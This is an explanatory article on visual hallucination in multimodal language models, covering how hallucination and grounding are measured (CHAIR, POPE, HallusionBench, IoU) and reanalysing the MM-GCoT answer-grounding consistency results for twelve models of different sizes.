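# Visual hallucination in multimodal language models: model size and answer-grounding consistency

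## Visual hallucination, grounding and how each is measured

A multimodal language model, also called a vision-language model, is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A user can give it a photograph and ask for a description or ask about something in the picture. OpenAI's GPT-4V, from 2023, was an early example in wide use. Other examples include Google's Gemini and the open models LLaVA and Qwen-VL.

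Visual hallucination is when a model's output about an image includes something the image does not support, such as a caption that mentions a bench when the photograph has none. Grounding means tying an answer to the part of the image that supports it, usually by drawing a rectangle around that part. The best-known hallucination tests check only a model's words, so they miss cases where the model names an object's colour correctly but draws the rectangle around a different object.

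### How an image reaches the language model

Most multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, roughly one per patch of the image. A connecting module converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image and the user's question as one sequence and generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

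*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes two common designs for the connecting module. In LLaVA, a small network projects the image vectors into the language model's input space. In InstructBLIP, a Q-Former uses a set of learned queries to extract relevant information from the image. Developers usually train the connecting module first, on captioned images from the web, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. They then train the system on questions and instructions about images. A few systems have no separate encoder. Fuyu-8B, for example, feeds image patches to the language model through a single linear layer.

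Errors can enter at every stage. The encoder may misclassify an object or lose fine detail, and the later stages receive only the encoder's output. A Q-Former inevitably discards some detail as well. A LLaVA-style projection keeps most of the detail, but Bai and colleagues cite evidence that the projected vectors remain unlike the vectors for words, which makes them harder for the language model to use.

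The language model also contributes a language prior, which is what text patterns alone make likely before the model uses the image. Bai and colleagues give the example of a model calling a red banana yellow because its training text overwhelmingly describes yellow bananas. The language model is usually much larger and stronger than the encoder, and Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* that this gap in ability leads the combined system to rely too heavily on text. Training images add a related bias, so a model trained on many pictures of kitchens may report a microwave wherever there is a refrigerator. Long answers make hallucination worse because attention shifts from the image towards the text already generated.

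It is hard to tell from a wrong answer which stage failed. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) investigated this for an earlier generation of captioning systems. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions the captioning errors resembled. One system described a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, though the picture had no fork. The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model's top prediction was "fork". The systems that hallucinated more also tended to make errors that resembled the text-only model's predictions.

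### Wrong answers, and right answers without the evidence

Suppose someone photographs a fruit bowl and asks a model what colour the banana is, and the model answers "yellow". If the banana is red, the answer is wrong. If it is yellow, the answer is right, but the user can't tell from the answer alone how the model reached it. The model might well have said "yellow" with no photograph at all. It might also have taken the colour from a lemon beside the banana, in which case it would draw its rectangle around the lemon when asked where it had looked.

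Authors disagree on whether a right answer of this sort counts as hallucination. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) defines visual hallucination as a discrepancy between what the image contains and what the text states, which excludes correct answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, include them. They note that in older research on visual question answering the term mainly meant language bias (answering from the statistics of questions and answers), and that it came to mean failures of perception only later. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, define "language hallucination" as a perception formed without relevant visual input. This definition could cover a lucky guess, but their diagnosis classifies only wrong answers. Shu and colleagues use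 the term "misalignment" instead of "hallucination".

The same split exists for text. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model that copies the name is faithful to the passage but wrong about who holds the office now, while one that names the current holder is right but has no support in the passage. With images, the choice of definition changes the measured hallucination rate, because a model that guesses well from priors has a low rate under the narrow definition and may have a high one under the wide definition.

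### Object, attribute and relation errors

Most authors classify plainly wrong statements by what they get wrong. An object hallucination names an object that is not in the image or misidentifies one that is. An attribute hallucination gets the object right but a property wrong, as when a model calls a green apple red. A relation hallucination gets the objects right but the relation between them wrong. In an example from Shu and colleagues, an apple on a table is described as "floating in the air".

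Papers define the types of hallucination differently. Bai and colleagues count a wrong number of objects as an attribute error, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) counts it as an object-level error. Bai and colleagues would classify a false claim that a cup is on a table as a relation error, but *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as an attribute error. Hallucination rates by type are therefore hard to compare across studies.

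Object errors have received by far the most attention, partly because they are the easiest to check. They may also be the easiest for models to avoid. Chen and colleagues summarise R-Bench, a benchmark for relations, on which models were more prone to relation errors than object errors. A good score on a test of object presence is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids other kinds of error.

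### Bounding boxes and overlap

Researchers check where a model locates an object by asking it for a bounding box, a rectangle given as four numbers. Wu and colleagues, for instance, record a paper plate as [0.530, 0.523, 0.268, 0.173], which gives the box's left edge, top edge, width and height as fractions of the image.

The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotator draws a 100 × 100 pixel box around the banana, and the model draws one of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 in total, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. Researchers commonly accept anything above 0.5 as a correct location. If the model's box is 40 pixels off, the IoU falls to 6,000 / 14,000, or about 0.43, and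 the box counts as a miss.

IoU also penalises boxes that are too large. A 200-pixel-square box that contains the whole banana and much of the fruit bowl scores only 10,000 / 40,000 = 0.25. An accurate box shows that the model can find the banana, which makes it more likely that the model based its colour answer on that region. It doesn't prove this, because the model produces the box on request, as a further output.

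### What the standard tests count

Three tests from 2018 and 2023 shaped current practice, and researchers still report all of them.

The oldest is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced to count invented objects in captions. It covers 80 everyday object types from MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to the 80 types ("player" becomes "person"), and compares the result with the objects that annotators outlined or mentioned in their own captions. Two scores follow:

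- CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

In the 2018 paper, CHAIR_s counts sentences, and each caption is one sentence. If a caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, but the image has no bench, CHAIR_i for that caption is one third, and CHAIR_s counts the whole caption as hallucinated. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

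Short captions tend to get better CHAIR scores. For CHAIR_s, this is because longer captions have more chances to contain an error. If every mention of an object had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 14% of captions with three objects would contain an error, compared with 46% of captions with twelve. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five models for a "short caption" and then a "brief description" of MSCOCO images. mPLUG-Owl's average output grew from 35.8 to 98.5 words, and its CHAIR_s rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP had the best scores under both instructions and also wrote the shortest captions, at about eight words.

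The greater number of object mentions in longer captions does not fully explain the increase in hallucination. If each mention were equally likely to be hallucinated, CHAIR_i would have stayed level, but for mPLUG-Owl it doubled, from 14.8% to 30.2%. The later parts of a long description seem to be less reliable, which fits the account of fading attention to the image. The effect varies between models. MiniGPT-4's captions grew more than fourfold, but its CHAIR_i rose only from 6.7% to 9.2%.

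Researchers now try to control for length by fixing the instructions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks every model for a detailed description and caps the output at 512 tokens, though descriptions can still differ in length below the cap. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) considers using CHAIR as a training signal by rewarding a model with 1 − CHAIR_i. A model could earn that reward by mentioning very little, and the paper proposes an F1-type score instead, which also accounts for objects the caption omits.

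Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) so that caption length would not affect the measurement. It replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" The original version asks six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset (popular), or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture (adversarial). The adversarial questions most directly test whether a model reports an object because it expects to find it. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on random objects to 81.4% on popular ones and 74.4% on adversarial ones.

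Several early models answered "yes" to nearly everything. MultiModal-GPT did so for every question in the popular and adversarial sets, which gave it an accuracy of exactly 50% and an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 66.67. Li and colleagues argued that POPE is stable because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.67 and 68.65 across four wordings of the question. This is weak evidence, since LLaVA answered "yes" over 95% of the time on the original wording, and a model that always answers "yes" gets the same F1 under any wording. Their comparison with captions is more persuasive, because none of the 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP said were absent appeared in its captions.

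*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an expanded version of POPE, with 27,000 questions drawn from three image collections. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) tests hallucination detectors on POPE and on a similar set built from a fourth collection. Some teams also train on POPE-style questions. For example, *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a model on about 160,000 such question-and-answer pairs before scoring it on POPE. A gain after such training may partly reflect practice at this kind of question.

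HallusionBench, from Guan and colleagues, tests whether models rely on their language prior instead of the image. It has 346 images and 1,129 yes/no questions. People edited 181 of the images by hand so that the correct answer to a question could change. Some questions make no sense without the image, while those that can be answered from general knowledge are asked both with and without one. In one case, an edited map swapped Delaware and Arizona, and GPT-4V still treated Delaware as the farthest north.

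The strictest score, question-pair accuracy, gives credit only when a model answers a question correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V answered 67.6% of individual questions correctly but only 31.4% of question pairs, while random guessing scored 46.0% and 15.6%. These results are for 2023 models, but the test is still in use. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) uses it with POPE, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, treats it as a negative control on ordinary question-answering scores.

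POPE, CHAIR and HallusionBench do not show which region of the image an answer is based on. A model can correctly answer "yes" on POPE by recognising a car, or by recognising a parking meter and assuming there is a car. CHAIR checks a caption against a single list of objects for the whole image. HallusionBench comes closest, because a model that changes its answer when the picture changes must be using something in the picture, but the test does not identify what. Wu and colleagues make this objection to both POPE and HallusionBench. Their benchmark requires the model to give an answer and its bounding box together, and separately measures how often the two agree.

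### Size, capability and release date

Model size and capability are different, though "larger" and "more capable" are often used interchangeably. Size is measured by parameter count, the number of learned values in a model, usually given in billions. In this literature, capability means scores on general benchmarks. Release date is a separate factor, because newer models of any size benefit from better data and training methods.

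Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on *DO-Bench*, which asks yes/no questions about whether objects are present. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 2025, scored 64.1% accuracy, while LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 2023, scored 33.5% despite having over four times as many parameters. This gap mostly reflects the difference between model generations. Guan and colleagues reported less hallucination as size rose from 0.8 to 13 billion parameters, but the models they compared also differed in developer and training data.

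A model that scores better on other measures can also hallucinate more. Rohrbach and colleagues found that when they trained the TopDown captioning system directly for CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, its score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Li and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 did better than LLaVA on POPE but worse on general visual questions.

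Closed models provide little evidence about the effect of size because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. Guan and colleagues leave the count blank for GPT-4V, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision. The clearest evidence comes from families that one developer released in several sizes, such as Qwen2.5-VL, which ranges from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Even within a family, the larger models tend to do better on general benchmarks, so a difference between models could be due to size itself or to their greater general capability.

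## How answer accuracy and grounding accuracy are combined into one score

To compare models on whether their answers and locations agree, researchers need questions with a known answer and a known bounding box. Wu and colleagues published such a dataset in March 2025, called MM-GCoT (multimodal grounded chain-of-thought). It has 24,022 examples about 5,033 photographs, with 23,028 examples for training and 994 for testing. Each example includes an answer and reasoning steps that name objects and give their boxes.

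### The MM-GCoT questions

The photographs come from Visual Genome, a public collection in which people drew boxes around objects and wrote short descriptions of regions. Wu and colleagues built their questions from these annotations in four stages:

1. They matched region descriptions to object boxes by overlap, and accepted a match only when exactly one region overlapped the object enough.
2. They linked the matched objects into a graph of spatial and semantic relations, then sampled paths through the graph. A path might run from a keyboard to a mouse near it, and on to a figurine next to the mouse.
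3. They used templates to gather the boxes, attributes and relations along each path.
4. A language model rewrote the filled templates as fluent questions.

A language model also checked the training examples, while people checked the test examples.

The figurine path is a real example, in which the question asks for the colour of a desk figurine next to a black and brown mouse near the keyboard. The worked solution locates the keyboard at [0.540, 0.562, 0.460, 0.367], then the mouse, then the figurine at [0.050, 0.420, 0.138, 0.407], and gives the answer "Yellow". If the desk has only one figurine, a model could find it without first locating the keyboard and the mouse.

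The questions fall into three splits:

| Split | What the question asks | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A property of an object, such as the figurine's colour | 5,183 | 459 |
| Judgement | Whether a description is true, such as whether a stuffed animal is a bear | 12,849 | 206 |
| Object | What something is, such as the tag on the front of a toy bear | 4,996 | 329 |

Judgement questions have yes/no answers, so a model can get many of them right by guessing. They make up a fifth of the test questions but count for a third of the reported average, because Wu and colleagues weight the three splits equally. With 206 judgement questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

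### Asking for the answer or the box first

Most existing models do not produce step-by-step solutions with boxes unless trained to, so the 2025 test scores only the final answer and its box. Wu and colleagues ask for these in two orders. In answer-first prompting, the model answers the question and then gives the box in the next turn. In grounding-first prompting, it gives the box and then answers.

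With answer-first prompting, the model answers before it draws the box, so the box cannot influence the answer. A correct box shows that the model can find the object it has just described. Wu and colleagues consider this easier than grounding-first prompting, which they regard as closer to what they want to measure because the model has to find the evidence before it answers. Even then, the answer may not depend on the box. In one of their examples, InternVL2.5-78B draws its box around the wrong region and still answers correctly.

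Grounding-first prompting also tests whether a model can follow an unfamiliar instruction. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered fewer than half of the Judgement questions correctly when prompted this way, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its failure to produce the requested output. An answer marked wrong under this prompting may therefore reflect a formatting problem.

Counting questions give a more specific reason to ask for boxes first. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer with Evidence*, study questions about roadside camera images, such as how many cars are waiting. A model that answers first gives a number before it has listed the cars, and in one of their examples a model reports one car and then boxes two. They trained a model to list its boxes before answering, and the share of stated counts that matched the number of boxes rose from 26.6% to 93.7%. Much of that gain comes from the format,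 because the model only has to count the boxes it has just written. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, changed the order only in the prompt.

A revised version of the paper by Wu and colleagues has since appeared at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. According to a Papernotes summary of this version, the benchmark now has 1,200 samples and a third prompting order, in which the model locates each object in the chain before answering. The consistency formula is the same.

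### When an answer or a box counts as right

Wu and colleagues count an answer as right when its text matches the reference answer, and a box as right when it meets the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. These rules can reject a good answer, such as "gold" for the figurine, or a loose box around the right object.

Differences in box format can also cause errors. The last two numbers of an MM-GCoT box must be its width and height, because the keyboard's third number (0.460) is smaller than its first (0.540) and so cannot be the position of the right edge. Other systems give the positions of two opposite corners. The model in *Answer with Evidence*, for example, writes them as whole numbers from 0 to 1,000.

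A scorer must convert every model's boxes to the same format before comparing them. Suppose a model locates the paper plate from the earlier example perfectly but gives the box's corners, [0.530, 0.523, 0.798, 0.696]. If the scorer reads the last two numbers as width and height, the box runs off the edge of the photograph and the IoU drops from 1 to about 0.08. Even if the scorer trims the box at the edge, the IoU is only about 0.21. Wu and colleagues state the overlap rule but do not explain how they convert formats. A conversion error would lower a model's grounding accuracy and consistency but leave its answer accuracy unchanged, which is the pattern counted as hallucination in this test.

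### The consistency formula

Each response falls into one of four groups: both the answer and the box are right, only the answer is right, only the box is right, or neither is. Wu and colleagues define answer-grounding consistency as:

consistency = both right / (both right + only the answer right + only the box right)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets both the answer and the box right on 60, only the answer on 15 and only the box on 10. Its consistency is the number of questions with both right divided by the number with at least one right, which is 60 / 85, or 70.6%. This calculation has the same form as IoU, with sets of questions in place of areas.

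The formula leaves out the other 15 questions, on which the model got both parts wrong, so a very weak model can have a perfect score. If a model gets both parts right on 10 questions and both wrong on 90, its consistency is 10 / 10, or 100%. Consistency therefore needs to be read alongside the two accuracies.

A difference between the two accuracies also limits the score. The number of questions with both parts right cannot exceed the smaller of the two correct counts, and the number with at least one part right cannot be less than the larger, so consistency can be at most the smaller accuracy divided by the larger. In the answer-first setting, for instance, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 68.6% of Attribute questions correctly but drew a correct box for only 9.2%, so its consistency could not have been above 13.4%. A low score like this may mostly reflect the model's poor ability to draw boxes.

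If a model gets both the answer and the box right on 40 of 100 questions, only the answer right on 35, and neither right on the other 25, its consistency is 40 / 75, or 53.3%, even though every right box came with a right answer. This is the highest score possible for a model with 75% answer accuracy and 40% grounding accuracy.

### Comparing the score with chance

Papers usually report the two accuracies and the consistency, but not the share of all questions on which both parts were right. That share can be worked out from the other three figures. Let A be answer accuracy, G grounding accuracy, C consistency and J the joint share, all as fractions. Adding A and G counts the joint successes twice, so the share of questions with at least one part right is A + G − J. The definition of consistency then becomes:

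C = J / (A + G − J)

Solving for J gives:

J = C(A + G) / (1 + C)

In the first example, A is 0.75, G is 0.70 and C is 0.706, which gives a J of 0.60. The formula is exact within a split but only approximate for an average of several splits.

The joint share can then be compared with A × G, the share expected if getting the answer right were unrelated to getting the box right. In the first example, A × G is 0.75 × 0.70, or 52.5%, so the model got both right 7.5 percentage points more often than expected by chance. The table makes the same comparison for the other examples and adds a model whose answers and boxes are unrelated. Each row describes 100 questions.

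| Both right | Only answer right | Only box right | Neither right | Consistency | Highest possible consistency | Both right expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 70.6% | 93.3% | 52.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 40 | 35 | 0 | 25 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 30 |
| 30 | 45 | 10 | 15 | 35.3% | 53.3% | 30 |

The last two models have the same answer accuracy and the same grounding accuracy. Their consistency differs by 18 points because one model always answers correctly when its box is correct, while the other does so only as often as expected by chance.

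A joint share above chance does not prove that a model used the boxed region to reach its answer. A large object in good light is easier to describe and to box than a small one in a crowded scene. This difference in difficulty alone would make right answers and right boxes occur together more often than chance, even if the model arrived at them separately.

### Scores with other denominators

Consistency counts two different failures equally. A right answer with a wrong box may be a lucky guess. When the box is right but the answer is wrong, the model either found the evidence but misread it, or gave a valid answer that the text match rejected. *EvidenceRL* (2026), a study of language models that work from written evidence, separates these cases. It uses "lucky guess" for a correct answer that the evidence contradicts, and its "faithfulness" score is the share of correct answers that the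 evidence supports.

If applied to boxes, this score would be 60 / 75, or 80%, for the first model in the table. The other 20% of its correct answers have wrong boxes. But the score excludes wrong answers, so a model that answered only one question correctly, with the right box, would score 100%.

Guan, Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by all the questions. Their "grounded-count accuracy" counts a response as correct only when the answer is right and the boxes match the annotated set well enough. On this kind of measure, the model with 10 joint successes and 90 joint failures would score 10% instead of 100%. They calculate grounded-count accuracy with both a lenient and a strict text match, and describe it as a lower bound because even the lenient match can reject a valid answer.

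They also report "say-point consistency", the share of stated counts that equal the number of boxes drawn, even if the count and the boxes are wrong. A model that reports three cars and boxes three bicycles is consistent on this measure, but both parts are wrong under Wu and colleagues' formula. Two papers can therefore report very different "consistency" figures for the same responses.

### Earlier measures of where models look

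Researchers compared answers with image regions well before multimodal language models existed. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) mapped where people look when they answer questions about photographs. They showed people a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only the parts that someone else would need to answer the question. Other people who saw only the sharpened versions answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for those who saw the original photographs.

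Das and colleagues then compared these maps with the attention maps of two question-answering models, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of the image. The models' highest correlation with the human maps was 0.26, while the human maps correlated with one another at 0.62. A program that predicted where people look in general, without using the question, reached 0.50. Much of its advantage over the models arose because photographers and viewers both tend to favour the centre of a picture. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that were concentrated on the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best model's to 0.11.

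A box can also be correct for reasons that have little to do with the question. In one MM-GCoT example, a child fills 82% of the photograph, so a box around the whole picture would count as locating the child correctly. The child is only an intermediate object in that question, but grounding would be almost automatic if the final object were equally large.

The question-answering benchmark *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) includes a location score, which measures how much of a model's attention falls on the image region relevant to the question. Two leading models had location scores of 78.5% and 82.2%, but answered only 49.7% and 54.1% of questions correctly. The paper reports the two results separately, so its figures do not show how often a model answered correctly while attending to the wrong region. GQA also has a "consistency" score, but it measures whether a model contradicts itself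 across related questions, for example by calling the same apple red and then green.

Attention may also be a poor guide to what a model relies on. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) calls many earlier grounding measures "makeshift" because researchers had not established whether these measures reflected what mattered to the model's answer.

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, tested reliance more directly by removing objects from the model's input. They ran each question with all the detected objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as well grounded if it stays the same when the model receives only the relevant objects and changes when it receives only the irrelevant ones. For the fruit bowl, a model should still answer "yellow" when given only the banana, and should give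 a different answer when given everything except the banana. A model that answers "yellow" just because bananas are usually yellow fails the second condition.

Combining this result with whether the original answer was right sorts answers into the same four groups as the MM-GCoT formula. Across ten model set-ups, between 22.6% and 36.2% of answers were well grounded. OSCAR+, the most accurate model, answered 70.0% of the questions correctly, but only 20.4% of its answers were both correct and well grounded. Another 6.0% were well grounded but wrong. Those figures give a consistency of 26.8% under the MM-GCoT formula. VLR, which reasons through explicit symbolic steps, was less accurate at 57.4% but would have a consistency of 35.5%.

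Reich and colleagues also found that poorly grounded answers were less reliable when the usual answers to a question no longer applied. They tested models on a version of GQA in which question-answer patterns differed between training and testing. For UpDn, an attention-based model, the ratio of right to wrong answers fell from 1.35 to 0.77 on well-grounded questions and from 1.11 to 0.43 on the rest. This supports penalising a right answer that lacks the relevant evidence, because answering without that evidence can produce a wrong answer on a less typical image.

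The removal test depends on complete annotations. If a question is about the colour of a football shirt and the annotation marks only one player, the "irrelevant" objects may include a teammate in the same shirt. The model can then fail the test for giving the same answer, even though it used valid evidence. The test also requires three runs per question and an image already divided into objects, a format that suited the models of the time. Reich and colleagues say the test could be adapted to any model whose input can be split into relevant and irrelevant parts. Asking a multimodal language model for a box is much simpler, but it does not test whether the answer would change without the boxed object.

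## Twelve models on the paired test: larger against smaller

Wu and colleagues ran MM-GCoT on twelve open models from four families, with 0.5 to 78 billion parameters. The table gives each model's average over the three splits, in percent, for both prompting orders.

| Model | Answer-first: answers | Boxes | Consistency | Grounding-first: answers | Boxes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
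| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 59.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.6 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 68.3 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 64.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 74.9 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 62.1 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 75.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 | 72.8 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 64.7 | 23.1 | 19.8 | 36.6 | 31.5 | 18.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 66.5 | 43.8 | 37.8 | 56.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
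| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.0 | 47.2 | 42.2 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 48.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 65.2 | 40.1 | 35.4 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.8 | 48.5 | 47.2 | 29.0 | 68.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1 | 64.3 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 72.6 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 9.6 | 75.4 | 9.7 |

In the two LLaVA families, consistency rises with each increase in model size. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, it rises until the largest models (72B and 78B), where it falls. Across all four families, consistency rises in six of the eight steps from one size to the next. The same six rises and two falls appear with grounding-first prompting.

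Wu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is "not directly related" to parameter count, and that larger, stronger models are no less affected. The table supports the claim that there is no steady relation with size, but not a rule that larger models are worse, since most increases in size came with higher consistency. Model family matters more than size here. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has three times the consistency of LLaVA-OneVision-72B, which has 24 times as many parameters.

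### Consistency mostly tracks the boxes

With answer-first prompting, the twelve models vary little in answer accuracy (64.0% to 75.7%) but widely in box accuracy (0% to 64.3%). Ranking them by consistency therefore gives almost the same order as ranking them by box accuracy. The only exception is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which ranks sixth on box accuracy and fourth on consistency.

This is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' other finding that consistency is unrelated to a model's grounding ability, which they base on selected pairs of models. For example, InternVL2.5-38B answers 5.5 percentage points more of the Object questions correctly than the 8B model but gets 0.3 points fewer boxes right, a difference of one question out of 329. Across all twelve models, consistency and grounding accuracy are closely related, as the formula suggests they should be, because the lower of the answer and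 grounding accuracies limits the consistency score.

That limit is severe for the LLaVA models. LLaVA-OneVision-72B answers 75.7% of questions correctly but draws only 16.5% of boxes correctly, so its consistency could not have been much above 22% even if every correct box had come with a correct answer. The 0.5B model drew no correct boxes on 994 questions in either prompting order, probably because it cannot produce boxes in a usable form. If so, the rise in score from 0.5B to 7B is weak evidence about whether larger models ground their answers more consistently.

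### Qwen2.5-VL: the 7B model against the 72B

With answer-first prompting, the largest drop in consistency is between the 7B and 72B Qwen models, from 56.8% to 39.0%. Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models are not necessarily more reliable. The drop appears in all three splits. The table shows how often each model got both the answer and the box right, and how often it answered correctly when the box was right and when it was wrong. These percentages are calculated from the published figures for answer-first prompting on the two splits that do not use yes/no questions.

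| Split and model | Both right | Expected by chance | Answer right, given a right box | Answer right, given a wrong box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute, 3B | 42.9 | 41.0 | 75 | 67 |
| Attribute, 7B | 54.7 | 53.4 | 75 | 69 |
| Attribute, 72B | 35.3 | 33.7 | 79 | 73 |
| Object, 3B | 36.1 | 27.9 | 74 | 41 |
| Object, 7B | 45.3 | 37.0 | 71 | 35 |
| Object, 72B | 31.9 | 27.2 | 74 | 55 |

On Attribute questions, the 7B model gets 73.6% of answers and 72.5% of boxes right, with a consistency of 59.8%. The 72B model gets 75.5% of answers and 44.7% of boxes right, with a consistency of 41.6%. When their boxes are right, the 72B model answers correctly about 79% of the time and the 7B model about 75%. That difference is within sampling error, and the questions on which the 72B model found the object may have been easier. But there is no sign that the 72B model has particular trouble answering once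 it has found the object.

The 72B model scored lower because it drew fewer correct boxes than the 7B model. It got 44.7% of boxes and 75.5% of answers right, so its consistency could be at most 59.2%, just below the 7B model's actual score. If it had drawn as many correct boxes as the 7B model and still answered 79% of the questions with correct boxes correctly, its consistency would have been about 63%.

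Neither model's Attribute results show much connection between answer and box. Both models got the answer and box right together only one or two percentage points more often than they would have if the two were unrelated. The 7B model answered 69% of questions correctly even when its box was wrong. The difference between that and its 75% has a margin of error of about nine points, so it could be due to chance. A consistency of 59.8% therefore looks better than it is, because a model with the same answer and box accuracies but no link between the two would score about 58%. The 7B model's Judgement results also show little connection, with 87% of questions answered correctly when the box was right and 89% when it was wrong.

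The Object split, which asks what something is, shows a different pattern. The 7B model was right 71% of the time when its box was correct and 35% of the time when it was not. Its joint share is 8 points above chance, and the 72B model's is nearly 5 points above. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model which has found the target can use that region to name it. Differences in difficulty between objects would also produce some of this link.

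The 72B model's boxes were again less accurate, with 43.2% correct against the 7B model's 64.1%. With the 7B model's box accuracy, its consistency would have been about 59%, level with the 7B model's 59.1%. On Object questions where its box was wrong, the 72B model still answered 55% correctly, compared with 35% for the 7B model. Perhaps the larger model is better at guessing what an object is from the rest of the scene, which would count as more hallucination under the wide definition. Or perhaps it found the right object on many of these questions, and the scorer rejected the box. These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the larger model, and the accuracies alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

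InternVL2.5's fall at the largest size is less uniform. From 38B to 78B, consistency drops from 44.3% to 33.1% on Attribute questions and from 43.5% to 26.1% on Judgement questions, but rises from 38.9% to 47.0% on Object questions, the best Object score in that family. Changes in how often the model draws the correct box also account for most of this pattern. Compared with the 38B model, the 78B model's rate of correct boxes was lower on Attribute and Judgement questions and 10 points higher on Object questions.

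### When the model gives its box first

With grounding-first prompting, Qwen2.5-VL-72B draws 75.4% of boxes correctly, more than any other model in either prompting order, but then gives the right answer only 9.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues treat this as evidence about reasoning. They note that the 72B model beats the 7B model by 2.4 points on Attribute boxes but trails it by 40.6 points on consistency, and infer that the ability to locate things does not carry over into answering.

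The yes/no questions make a simpler explanation more likely, that most of the 72B model's replies contained no answer that the text match could recognise. On the Judgement split the model got 23.3% of answers right (48 of 206), compared with 85.9% with answer-first prompting. Random guessing should be right about half the time if "yes" and "no" are equally common as correct answers. To score 23% while answering every question, the model would have to identify the correct answer and then give the opposite, which is much less likely. If its recognisable answers were still 85.9% accurate, it gave one on roughly 56 of the 206 questions. On the Object split it got one answer right out of 329.

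Wu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure for the 3B model, which scored 37.4% on Judgement questions. The 72B model scored even lower, yet they interpret its result as a gap between seeing and reasoning. They don't report how many replies lacked a usable answer. A model that returned only correct boxes, with no answers, would have a consistency of zero on this test without making a false statement about any image.

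Qwen2.5-VL's loss of answer accuracy also varies unusually with model size. It loses 43 points at 3B, 21 at 7B and 65 at 72B, whereas in the other three families the smallest model loses the most. InternVL2.5 loses 28 points at 4B and about 6 at both 38B and 78B, and LLaVA-OneVision loses 44 points at 0.5B and only 3 at 72B. A gradual weakness in reasoning would be unlikely to produce Qwen2.5-VL's pattern, but a particular response habit in one model could.

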